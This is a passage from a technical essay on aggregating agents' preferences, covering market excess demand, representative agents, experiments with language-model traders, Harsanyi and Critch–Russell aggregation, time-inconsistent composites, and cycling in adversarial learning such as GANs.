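The dealer profits from this. Over the two days, Carol and Dan start with 24 mushrooms and 24 peppers and end up with 23.4 of each. Both are better off than if they had not traded, so the dealer has not run a money pump on them. But they have missed a sure gain, because each gets 7.8 meals and would have had 8 if they had traded with one another at one pepper per mushroom.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows how irregular a market can be. It concerns *excess demand*, which is the amount of each good that the traders want at given prices, minus the amount they already have. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists three properties that a market's excess demand inherits from its traders:

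1. *Continuity.* A small change in prices never makes it jump.
2. *Walras's law.* Its total value is zero, because traders pay for what they buy with what they sell.
3. *Homogeneity.* Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

By the theorem, any function from prices to quantities with these three properties is the excess demand of some market of ordinary utility maximizers, at all prices above a minimum that can be as close to zero as you like. Each trader in that market always wants more of every good, prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one, and starts with some of everything. No other property of the traders' individual demands has to carry over to the market, so the market can violate the weak axiom. Hugo Sonnenschein posed the problem in the early 1970s, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu soon solved it. In Debreu's version, the market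 needs only as many traders as there are goods.

Prices in such a market may never settle. If Carol and Dan trade only with each other, supply matches demand at just one price, one pepper per mushroom. At any higher price, they want more than the 12 mushrooms they have. If the shortage then pushes the price up, it moves further from one pepper per mushroom.

Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that the theorem still holds when all traders have the same preferences and almost the same income. A market of copies of one AI model could therefore lack a utility function if the copies had slightly different budgets.

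The theorem shows that such markets are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common. Kirman notes that differences between people can even make a market more orderly than its members. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income band contains fewer people, total demand for a good falls as its price rises, even if some individuals buy more of it. This is consistent with Kirman and Koch's result because Hildenbrand assumes a very large population with a smooth spread of incomes. French and British household data fit his conclusion. *Equilibrium Stability and Uniqueness with a Large Number of Commodities* (2026) studies another favourable case, with many goods and patient consumers.

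Group demand also keeps some structure when the group has fewer members than there are goods. If a single consumer's income is adjusted to offset price changes, raising the price of tea by a penny changes their coffee purchases by as much as raising the price of coffee by a penny changes their tea purchases. Chiappori and Ekeland show that an efficient group of H people can depart from this symmetry in at most H − 1 independent ways. In several studies of household spending, people living alone passed a test for symmetry but families of two or more failed it. Couples satisfied the looser condition for a group of two, which allows at most one independent departure.

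### When one agent can represent a market

If a representative agent has to describe a group's purchases under every distribution of income, moving a dollar from one person to another must not change what the group buys. Antonelli showed in 1886, and Gorman in 1953, that everyone must then spend an extra dollar in the same way, however rich they are. Alice and Bob fail this condition because Alice spends two thirds of each extra dollar on peppers and Bob spends one third. Moving a dollar from Alice to Bob therefore cuts their total spending on peppers by about 33 cents.

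A representative agent is easier to find if each person always receives a fixed share of total income. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) studies consumers who double all their purchases when their income doubles. With fixed shares, any group of these consumers buys what a single consumer would, but that consumer's preferences depend on the shares. If Alice and Bob have equal incomes, together they spend half on peppers and half on mushrooms, like someone with the utility function log p + log m. If Alice has three quarters of the income, they spend seven twelfths on peppers, and the utility function becomes 7 log p + 5 log m. Carol and Dan also double their purchases when their incomes double, but they have no representative because their shares of income change with the price of mushrooms.

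A group can also act as one agent if its members agree on a measure of their joint welfare and redistribute income to maximize it at every price. Or a designer can put only one consumer in the market. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026) models language-model agents as firms that all serve an orchestrator, the program that assigns their work. The orchestrator is the only consumer, so the distribution of wealth between consumers cannot matter.

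Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, set a stricter test for a representative agent. It must have the same kind of utility function as the members, and the utility it assigns to their average holdings must equal the average of their utilities. Moving a pepper from one member to another leaves average holdings unchanged, so it must also leave average utility unchanged. For privately owned goods, this holds only if each extra unit adds as much utility as the last. Logarithmic utilities don't meet this condition, so Alice and Bob have no representative in this sense, even with fixed incomes.

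A representative agent can also predict every choice a group makes without accurately reflecting what the members want. In *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, Jerison (1997) constructs a group of two people with equal incomes whose total purchases always match those of one utility maximizer. If the price of one good doubles, each person needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but their representative needs only 12% more. If the price doubles and both incomes rise by 40%, both people are worse off, but the representative prefers the new situation.

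This happens because the representative's preferences come only from what the pair buys. At prices between the original and the doubled price, the two people need different amounts of compensation, so if they have equal incomes and one has just enough, the other has too little. Jerison gives them tastes that make them buy much less of the good as soon as they are worse off than at the start. A price rise costs little to someone who buys little, so judging by their purchases, the pair seem to need little compensation.

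Such a large gap requires unusual preferences. In Jerison's original 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income was enough to bring the representative into agreement with the members. The gap also stays small for ordinary price changes if members receive fixed shares of income and buy more of every good as they get richer. For example, if a representative always splits its spending equally between two goods, doubling one price produces a gap of at most about 6%. Nobody knows whether AI traders would have preferences that keep the gap small. An engineer who worked out a market's goal from its purchases could therefore arrive at a coherent utility function that violates the Pareto condition.

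### Listing who owns what

So far, the outcomes have been the market's total stocks of each good. One reply is that outcomes should instead specify who owns what. Alice gaining 60,000 peppers and Bob gaining 60,000 peppers would then be different outcomes, which the market may rank differently. Alice accepting her offer would no longer contradict Bob refusing his. This definition is reasonable because traders care about what they own themselves, not about the total.

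Research on testing market theory gives the reply some support. After the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, many economists concluded that the theory made almost no testable predictions about markets as a whole. Chiappori and Ekeland describe 1996 work by Brown and Matzkin showing that it does make such predictions if an observer can see what each trader starts with, but not if the observer sees only the totals. However, these predictions describe how several utility maximizers behave together, so a market that fits them need not act like a single maximizer.

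The longer list does not give the market a utility function either. Suppose an outsider offers to take 1 pepper from Alice and give 3 to Bob, and Alice refuses. The outsider then offers to take 1 pepper from Bob and give 3 to Alice, and Bob refuses. Accepting both offers would have left each of them with 2 more peppers. The market prefers that result to the starting point, but it has a preference gap between either of these outcomes and the outcome of accepting only one offer. These preferences are strongly incomplete, like those of the pizza committee, so no utility function fits them.

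If the market allows side payments or contracts, Alice and Bob could use them to collect the extra peppers. But traders can also miss gains that require neither. In the model of one-to-one exchange in *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025), a trade that would benefit both sides can fail because their proposals are incompatible or because the goods cannot be divided.

### Experiments with language-model traders

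Researchers ran many markets of language models in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly measured prices and efficiency. No published experiment appears to test whether a whole market's choices fit a single ranking. Measuring efficiency does not answer this question, because a market can be fully efficient whether Alice or Bob owns nearly everything, yet its response to the same offer can be opposite in the two cases.

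The results on efficiency are mixed. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic experiments in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. Markets of language models approached the equilibrium price more slowly than human markets or not at all, and allocated goods less efficiently. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models that traded an asset usually kept its price near its fundamental value, without the bubbles and crashes common in human experiments.

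*Artificial Institutions* (2026) bears more directly on aggregation. It gave language-model traders the same private values and costs under five sets of trading rules, so any difference in the markets' outcomes had to come from the rules. For example, two traders who could both gain from a deal may never reach one if traders are paired at random and have only one round of proposals. An observer inferring the traders' goals from such a market's results could mistake an effect of the rules for a preference.

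*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* comes closest to testing consistency, because it checked whether matches were stable. A match is unstable if two participants would both rather have each other than the partners they got, which means they have missed a gain. The main theoretical predictions about stability held for language models.

Hidden history can also affect a market's prices. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), language models decided whether to buy or sell, while fixed rules set the price and size of each order. Prices were path-dependent, a pattern that conventional simulated traders did not reproduce. This came at least partly from the traders themselves, who judged losses against reference points that shifted with past prices. By contrast, Alice and Bob remember no past prices, but their market still depends on its history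 because past trades determine who is rich.

Some markets have coherent prices by design. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten language models bet on questions through an automated dealer. The dealer's price for outcome i was

e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

where qᵢ is the number of shares sold in that outcome and b controls how fast prices move. These prices always add up to 1, whatever the traders believe. That did not make them accurate, because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. The formula also does nothing to keep prices consistent between separate markets on linked questions.

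Researchers already have the tools to test a market's coherence directly, but have mostly used them on single models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes tests based on the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function exactly when it satisfies this axiom. To test beliefs, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) treats a model's stock-market forecasts as prices and calculates the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. It found that incoherence was common and often sizable. Experimenters could check a market's total purchases against the axiom and apply the betting test to its prices.

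A test on purchases can miss incoherence, depending on how prices and incomes vary. Jerison notes that data on total spending over time rarely violate revealed-preference axioms. One likely reason is that incomes usually grow, so people could not have afforded this year's purchases last year, and the two years' choices cannot conflict. The dealer who traded with Carol and Dan avoided this problem by changing the price while keeping their holdings the same.

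Another approach would be to move resources from one trading model to another, keep the totals the same, and check whether the pair still gives the same answer to an outside offer. An experimenter could do this in a setup like that of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), where two language models trade two, six or ten resources and the experimenters set their holdings and values.

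## Joint plans for components with different beliefs or patience

In Alice and Bob's market, the weight on each trader's utility shifts with their wealth. A designer building a composite to act for several components can instead fix those weights and have the composite maximize the weighted sum. This composite is coherent because a weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function. The method works well as long as the components agree about probabilities and are equally patient.

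### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a weighted sum is also the only option in this case. His theorem assumes that the components share their beliefs and that each of them maximizes expected utility, as does the composite. It also assumes that if every component is indifferent between two gambles, the composite is too. The composite's utility for any gamble x is then

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

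where u₁ to uₙ are the components' utilities, and the weights a₁ to aₙ and the constant b are the same for every gamble.

The last assumption means that the composite's utility can depend only on the components' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each component's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for the two, and so is the composite's. Other odds give the correspondingly weighted average. For this to hold for every mixture, the composite's utility must be a weighted sum of the components' utilities plus a constant.

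If we give David and John equal weight and add up their utilities, cheese pizza scores 0, mushroom 3, anchovy 4, pepperoni 5 and sausage 8. This removes the preference gaps, but it also removes the vetoes, so the composite would swap mushroom for anchovy even though John objects.

The theorem does not determine the weights, which can even be negative. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that a negative weight lets a composite oppose a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent. If the composite must also share any preference that some components hold and none oppose, every weight has to be positive.

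A composite that only slightly violates unanimity still has a utility close to a weighted sum of its components' utilities. Suppose that whenever every component finds x at least as good as y, the composite rates x at most ε below y. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that the composite's utility is then always within ε/2 of some such sum.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

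Fixed weights can miss gains when the components' beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake after seeing its colour. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about the colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

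If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, and so does Bob.

No fixed weighting of Alice's and Bob's utilities produces the bet. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum, with weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake. Above 2/3, Alice gets all of it whatever its colour, and below 1/3, Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but then one person never gets more than half the cake and so expects a utility of at most 20.

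The robot can carry out the bet if its weights change with what it sees. Under Critch and Russell's rule, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the observation. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. The robot also uses each person's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person.

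A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if any alternative that is better for one person is worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a plan is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some starting weights. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, both weights would always change by the same factor, and the robot would in effect maximize a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

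Over time, small differences in accuracy can transfer almost all the influence to one component. If one component gives each of twenty observations a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.5, the first ends up with about 38 times the second's weight. The second accepted the plan because it expected its own forecasts to do better. Critch and Russell warn that such joint plans depend on the parties keeping to them after the implicit bets are settled, and assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

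### One imagined agent

Critch and Russell derive their rule from what they call the *mixture lemma*. According to the lemma, a plan is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when it is optimal for some imagined single agent that is unsure whether it lives in Alice's world or Bob's, and whose initial probabilities for the two worlds are the starting weights. Only Alice's utility counts in Alice's world, where the cake is red with probability 0.9, and only Bob's counts in his, where it is green with probability 0.9. If the agent starts at 0.5 for each world and sees a red cake, it raises the probability of Alice's world to 0.9 and gives her the cake.

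The lemma gives considerable support to the view that the composite is an agent. A single expected-utility maximizer could have chosen any joint plan that is Pareto-optimal from the start, meaning one that leaves no gains unclaimed, even if the components disagree about both facts and goals. But the lemma does not apply to composites that miss gains, such as the pizza committee.

The imagined agent's goal is also unusual, because what it values depends on whose model of the world is true. An observer who records only who gets the cake will see the robot favour Alice on some days and Bob on others. To fit a utility function to these choices, the observer must include the colour in the outcomes, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about it. The robot's current weights, like wealth in a market, are a hidden state that cannot be inferred from its options.

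We also cannot infer the robot's belief about the colour from its choices, because they would fit an agent with any probability of red between 0 and 1 if we rescaled its utilities for red and green cakes to compensate. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that choices generally do not determine beliefs when utilities may depend on the state of the world.

### Unanimity and dictatorship

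A stricter standard requires the composite to have a probability for red and, separately, a utility function that ignores colour. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share and that its decisions are Pareto-optimal. They prove that, under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must be those of a single member.

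Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995, which he summarizes in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). It applies when the components and the composite all maximize expected utility, and the components have different beliefs and goals. If the composite respects every strict preference that all its components share, it must copy either one component's probabilities or one component's utilities. No composite can also be indifferent whenever all its components are, and prefer one option to another whenever some component does and no component has the opposite preference.

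Suppose the robot in the cake example can also hand out vouchers, each worth one unit of utility to the person named on it and nothing to the other. Alice is indifferent between nine vouchers for certain and ten if the cake is red. Bob is indifferent too, because he doesn't care about Alice's vouchers. If the robot is to be indifferent as well, it must either give red a probability of 0.9 or give Alice's utility no weight. By the same argument with Bob's vouchers, it must either give red a probability of 0.1 or give Bob's utility no weight. It cannot give red both probabilities, so it has to give one owner's utility no weight.

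Letting the composite leave some gambles unranked does not solve the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) studies components that consider many probabilities possible, but some more plausible than others. A composite of the same kind that respects unanimity must ignore at least one component unless some probability estimate is among the most plausible for all of them. If one component finds 0.50 the most plausible probability and another finds 0.51, the composite must ignore at least one component, however similar their views are otherwise. However, the theorem assumes that the composite can rank any two certain outcomes. The pizza committee cannot, so it can respect unanimity without ignoring anyone.

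### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin himself responds that a composite need not respect every unanimous preference. He imagines a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour, some because they expect it to end the traditional way of life and others because they expect that way of life to survive it. Mongin calls such agreement, like Ann and Bob's about the reform, *spurious unanimity*, and argues that it gives an outside organization no reason to fund the bridge.

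The bet on the cake is spurious in the same way. Alice prefers it to sharing only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no single probability would make both prefer the bet. Pitis adds that such bargains are a bad idea when the composite knows more than the components. If the robot knew that a coin toss would decide the colour, it would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, while sharing would give them 20 each. So whether the robot should accept the bet depends on whether its job is to follow its owners' judgments or to make them better off.

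Dictatorship is no longer necessary if the composite must follow the components' unanimous preferences only when they also agree about the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved in 2004 that the composite's utility is then a weighted sum of the components' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Their theorem does not determine the weights, but *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives further conditions that do. Under those conditions, the composite must rescale each component's utilities to run from 0 to 1, add them with equal weight, and average the beliefs equally.

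Even agreement about probabilities can mislead, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own ball and put it back. One ball in ten is white, and both people happen to draw white. Each gives a probability of 0.1 that the total number of white balls drawn is even. But someone who hears both forecasts can work out that both people drew white, so the total is two and certainly even. Averaging the forecasts would still give 0.1. The two people would correct the mistake if they heard each other's forecasts.

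If a composite simply averages its components' beliefs, a trader can exploit it when news arrives, and its decisions can also be inconsistent. Dietrich discusses an example from Gilboa and colleagues in which two gentlemen consider a duel. The first assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing, the second assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing, and both assign 0 to not fighting. Each is confident enough of winning to want the duel. A composite that averages their probabilities and utilities gives the first gentleman a 0.5 chance of winning and the duel an expected utility of −0.75, so it rejects a duel that both men want.

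Everyone then learns that the second gentleman does not have a superior weapon. According to the composite's earlier probabilities, this should raise the first gentleman's chance to 0.83 and make the duel worth about 0.08. But the gentlemen's updated beliefs average only 0.72, so the composite values the duel at −0.19 and still rejects it. Earlier, it would have planned to accept the duel on learning this fact.

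A *geometric average* avoids this. For two components with equal weight, we multiply their probabilities for each possible state of the world, take the square root, and rescale the results to sum to 1. For the optimist and the pessimist who forecast two software releases, each of the four combinations of on-time and late releases then has a probability of 0.25. The forecast for release B is therefore 0.5 both before and after release A ships, so a trader has nothing to exploit.

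Dietrich proves that, with three or more possible states, only one family of rules makes the composite an expected-utility maximizer that also updates its beliefs consistently. These rules add the components' utilities and take a geometric average of their beliefs, with weights that stay fixed as long as the utilities do. The proof assumes that small changes in the components' preferences never cause abrupt changes in the composite's, and that when all components have identical beliefs and are indifferent between two options, the composite is too. So a group can be a conventional rational agent if it sometimes overrides unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting beliefs. But its weights do not shift towards better forecasters, so the group learns nothing about whether the optimist or the pessimist is right.

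### When pooling benefits every component

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when pooling leaves every component better off by its own standards. They model a component as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. They assume that its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it favours more probable outcomes. This utility matches the score that language models usually learn to maximize. A component benefits from joining a composite if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

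The table gives an example with two components and three outcomes. The last column shows each component's expected utility under the distribution in that row. In a component's own row, it shows that component's expected utility under its own distribution.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Component 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
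| Geometric average | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |
| Simple average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |

Both components gain from the geometric average because it raises the probability of their shared favourite outcome and lowers the total probability of the outcomes they disagree about. The simple average leaves the favourite at 0.90 and makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that a simple average, with any weights, cannot benefit one component without harming another.

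With only two outcomes, geometric averaging cannot benefit every component either, because the pooled probability always falls between the components' own probabilities. If one component assigns outcome A a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.6, the pooled probability is below 0.9, so the first component loses. Both components lose if they favour different outcomes.

Mutual benefit is possible with three outcomes but not guaranteed. Suppose one component assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first benefits only if the pool assigns outcome 1 a probability above 0.8, and the second only if it assigns outcome 2 a probability above 0.8, which cannot both happen. Lee and colleagues prove that such incompatible sets of beliefs exist for any number of components, whatever positive weights the pool uses. They also show that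 a component can benefit from joining a composite while one of its own subcomponents loses.

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful may make hostile behaviour easier to elicit. If training puts more weight on a helpful component but keeps the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, something has to offset the change. Under further conditions, the weight on an opposing component must rise. Lee and colleagues stress that these components are parts of a mathematical model and need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network. Their measure of benefit also treats what a component predicts as what it wants. It would not capture the interests of Alice, who expects a red cake but does not care about its colour.

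### Different degrees of patience

Components can agree about every fact and still differ in how much they value the future. Suppose one component discounts rewards by a factor of 0.5 per day and another by 0.9, and a composite gives them equal weight. The composite can choose a reward of 10 today or 13 tomorrow. Tomorrow's reward is worth 13 × (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 9.1 today, so the composite takes the 10.

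If both dates move ten days later, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 1.75, and the 13 is worth about 2.04, so the composite plans to wait for the 13. When the tenth day comes, it takes the 10 instead, even though neither component's preference has changed. The impatient one always prefers the 10, but it discounts rewards ten days away so heavily that the patient one's preference determines the original plan.

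A trader can turn this into a money pump. The composite starts with a claim to 10 on day ten and pays a small fee today to swap it for 13 on day eleven. On day ten it pays another fee to swap back. If the composite foresees the second swap, it can refuse the first, but then it keeps the claim it currently likes less.

The problem is general because an average of different discount rates is not a constant rate. In the example, the composite values rewards on days 0, 1, 2 and 3 at 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427 of their size. The ratio of each value to the one before rises from 0.7 towards 0.9, so the composite is less patient about tomorrow than about the distant future. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group receive the same rewards over time but differ at all in patience, every efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time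 unless one member is a dictator. Decisions by vote are also intransitive. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they state that this holds even when the members value each day's reward identically, and they draw the same conclusion about a single decision maker with several "personalities". In laboratory experiments they also report, three quarters of people who chose for a group favoured the present in this way, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

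Pitis gives a version for artificial agents, in which a system chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted values of play and work gives 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, 3.18 for playing twice first, and 1.00 for playing forever. The system plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever, which has the lowest value of the four options.

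Pitis proves that no composite can avoid this for all possible components if it respects shared indifference, gives every component some influence and uses fixed weights. The system can solve this by multiplying each component's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the system starts work as planned. It only has to store one extra number per component.

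Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reach the same solution in a reply to Jackson and Yariv. They argue that the impossibility result assumes both that the group sticks to its plans and that its preferences do not depend on the date. If the weights can change with the date, the group can be consistent without a dictator. In the choice between 10 and 13, the patient component has about 357 times the impatient one's weight by day ten, so the composite still waits for the 13.

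This resembles Critch and Russell's rule for components with different beliefs, since both multiply the components' weights as time passes. But an impatient component loses influence whatever happens, while under Critch and Russell's rule a component does so only if its forecasts turn out worse than the others'.

Millner and Heal defend this with the example of twin sisters who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. A planner who keeps to the original plan leaves each sister with the results of her own choices. If the planner instead returned ten years later and applied the original equal weights again, they would want to redivide what was left, at Bertha's expense.

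Pitis is less willing to let the original plan control later decisions, because the system would then ignore later users' preferences. He proposes a compromise in which the system shifts gradually from its old weights towards current preferences. In a numerical test, preferences shifted over ten steps towards playing once every ten steps. A system that kept 98% of its inherited weights at each step played once, worked for 50 steps and then adopted the new pattern. By the original preferences, its plan was worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for playing once and working forever.

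## Adversarial pairs: debaters, attackers and defenders

A weighted sum of utilities can't produce a compromise between two components with exactly opposite goals. If one component's utility is u and the other's is −u, the weighted sum is (a − b)u, where a and b are the weights. Equal weights make the composite indifferent between all outcomes, and unequal weights give it the ranking of whichever component has more weight. Engineers still build such pairs because competition can make both components better at their tasks or reveal facts that a third party needs.

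### Matching pennies

Two players each show one side of a penny. The matcher wins the other's penny if the sides match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both start with heads and take turns switching to the best response to the other's current choice. The mismatcher changes to tails, the matcher follows, the mismatcher returns to heads, and the matcher follows again. After four moves, they have gone through all four combinations of sides and are back at the first.

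Each move turns the mover's one-penny loss into a one-penny win, and neither player's goal ever changes. But no score for the pair as a whole can rise at every move, because the fourth move returns the pair to the starting outcome. Cyclic majorities rule out a utility function in the same way. Anyone who charges a small fee for each move can also run a money pump on the pair, as on the majority committee.

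A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

Neural networks learn in small steps instead of jumping to the best reply. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), for example, a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyze a stripped-down version of this contest. One player controls a number x and has a loss of xy. The other controls a number y and has a loss of −xy. At each step, both change their own number in the direction that reduces their own loss, as if the other number were fixed:

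new x = x − hy

new y = y + hx

where h is the step size. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. After one step, the squared distance from it is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

With infinitely small steps, the pair circles the equilibrium forever at a constant distance, but with finite steps it spirals outwards. If h is 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so after one full turn of about 63 steps the pair is 37% further from the equilibrium than when the turn began. Noise doesn't cause this spiral, so averaging repeated runs would not help.

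The lack of a common score also makes progress hard to see. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues note in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) that the losses of a GAN's two networks are a poor guide to the quality of its images.

### How far a pair is from one optimizer

Most pairs have goals that partly agree and partly conflict. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show how to separate the two in any game with finitely many players and actions. They draw an arrow between every two outcomes that differ in one player's action, and label it with that player's gain. In a *potential game*, whenever one player changes action, a single function of the outcome changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Players who improve their positions one at a time then act like a single optimizer of that function. In matching pennies, players who take turns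 switching to their better action pass through all four outcomes and return to the first, gaining two pence at each step. No such function exists for this game, because it would have to rise by eight over the cycle and still return to its starting value.

Every finite game splits uniquely into a potential part, a *harmonic* part that only cycles, and a part that does not affect anyone's choices. Suppose two players play a game of pennies. The first gains s if the coins match and loses s if they differ, and the second gains t if they match and loses t if they differ. The potential part gives both players a stake of (s + t)/2 in matching. The harmonic part gives the first player a stake of (s − t)/2 and the second the opposite. These two parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up, which lets us calculate the share of the game that is harmonic.

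| First player's stake | Second player's stake | Potential part | Harmonic part | Harmonic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

In this family of games, the players cycle exactly when the harmonic share is above one half. More generally, the distance to the nearest potential game limits how much a pair can differ from a single optimizer. If changing each payoff by at most ε would produce a potential game, then at any equilibrium of that potential game, no player in the original game could gain more than 2ε by changing action.

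The remaining part of the split consists of payoffs that a player cannot influence, and it explains why the two thermostats settle down even though their goals conflict. Suppose the heater's score is the temperature, the cooler's is minus the temperature, and each machine shifts the room by two degrees when it runs. This is a zero-sum game, but each machine gains two points by switching on, whatever the other does. The pair therefore acts like one optimizer maximizing the number of machines running. The machines conflict only in how each affects the other's score. If running also lowered each machine's own score, both would score higher if both were off, and the pair would be a coherent optimizer of a goal that neither component has.

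For players that adjust continuous quantities, such as the weights of a neural network, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, introduced a similar split. They start with a square table J that records how the slope of each player's loss changes with every parameter. Any such table is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

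where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If J is symmetric everywhere, the players' steps follow the slope of a single function. If it is antisymmetric everywhere, their steps conserve a quantity, as the circling pair conserves its distance from the equilibrium. With losses of xy and −xy, the table has zeros on the diagonal and 1 and −1 off it, so it is purely antisymmetric. If both losses were xy, both off-diagonal entries would be 1 and the table would be purely symmetric.

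A small amount of the symmetric part can turn the spiral inwards. Suppose each player also pays a penalty of c/2 times the square of its own number. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by (1 − hc)² + h². With h at 0.1, this is below 1 if c is more than about 0.05, and the pair spirals inwards. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps. Letcher and colleagues observe that rotation can force such small steps that learning becomes impractically slow.

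The split of J describes a pair only near one point. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* that a differentiable game is not generally the sum of a potential game and a purely cycling one. They offer two decompositions of the whole game, but in each, one of the two parts has its intended property only approximately. So for neural networks, unlike for finite games, the cycling share can change during training, and no single figure describes it.

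### When learning never settles

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that circling is typical of a large class of learners. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Two players with finitely many actions play a zero-sum game.
2. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use all their actions with positive probability.
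3. Both players learn in continuous time by "following the regularized leader". Each keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the mixture with the highest total after subtracting a penalty, which usually favours spreading play over many actions.

From almost every starting point, play then returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players in which every linked pair plays a zero-sum game.

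The proof tracks the differences between the running totals of each player's actions. The learning rule moves and distorts a cloud of possible starting points but never changes its volume, so the points cannot all converge. A conserved quantity also keeps the totals from drifting to infinity. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system with these two properties keeps returning close to its earlier states.

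If the second condition fails, the players gradually stop using actions that are not part of any equilibrium, and then cycle among the rest. If the only equilibrium is a single fixed action for each player, as with the thermostats, the players converge to it.

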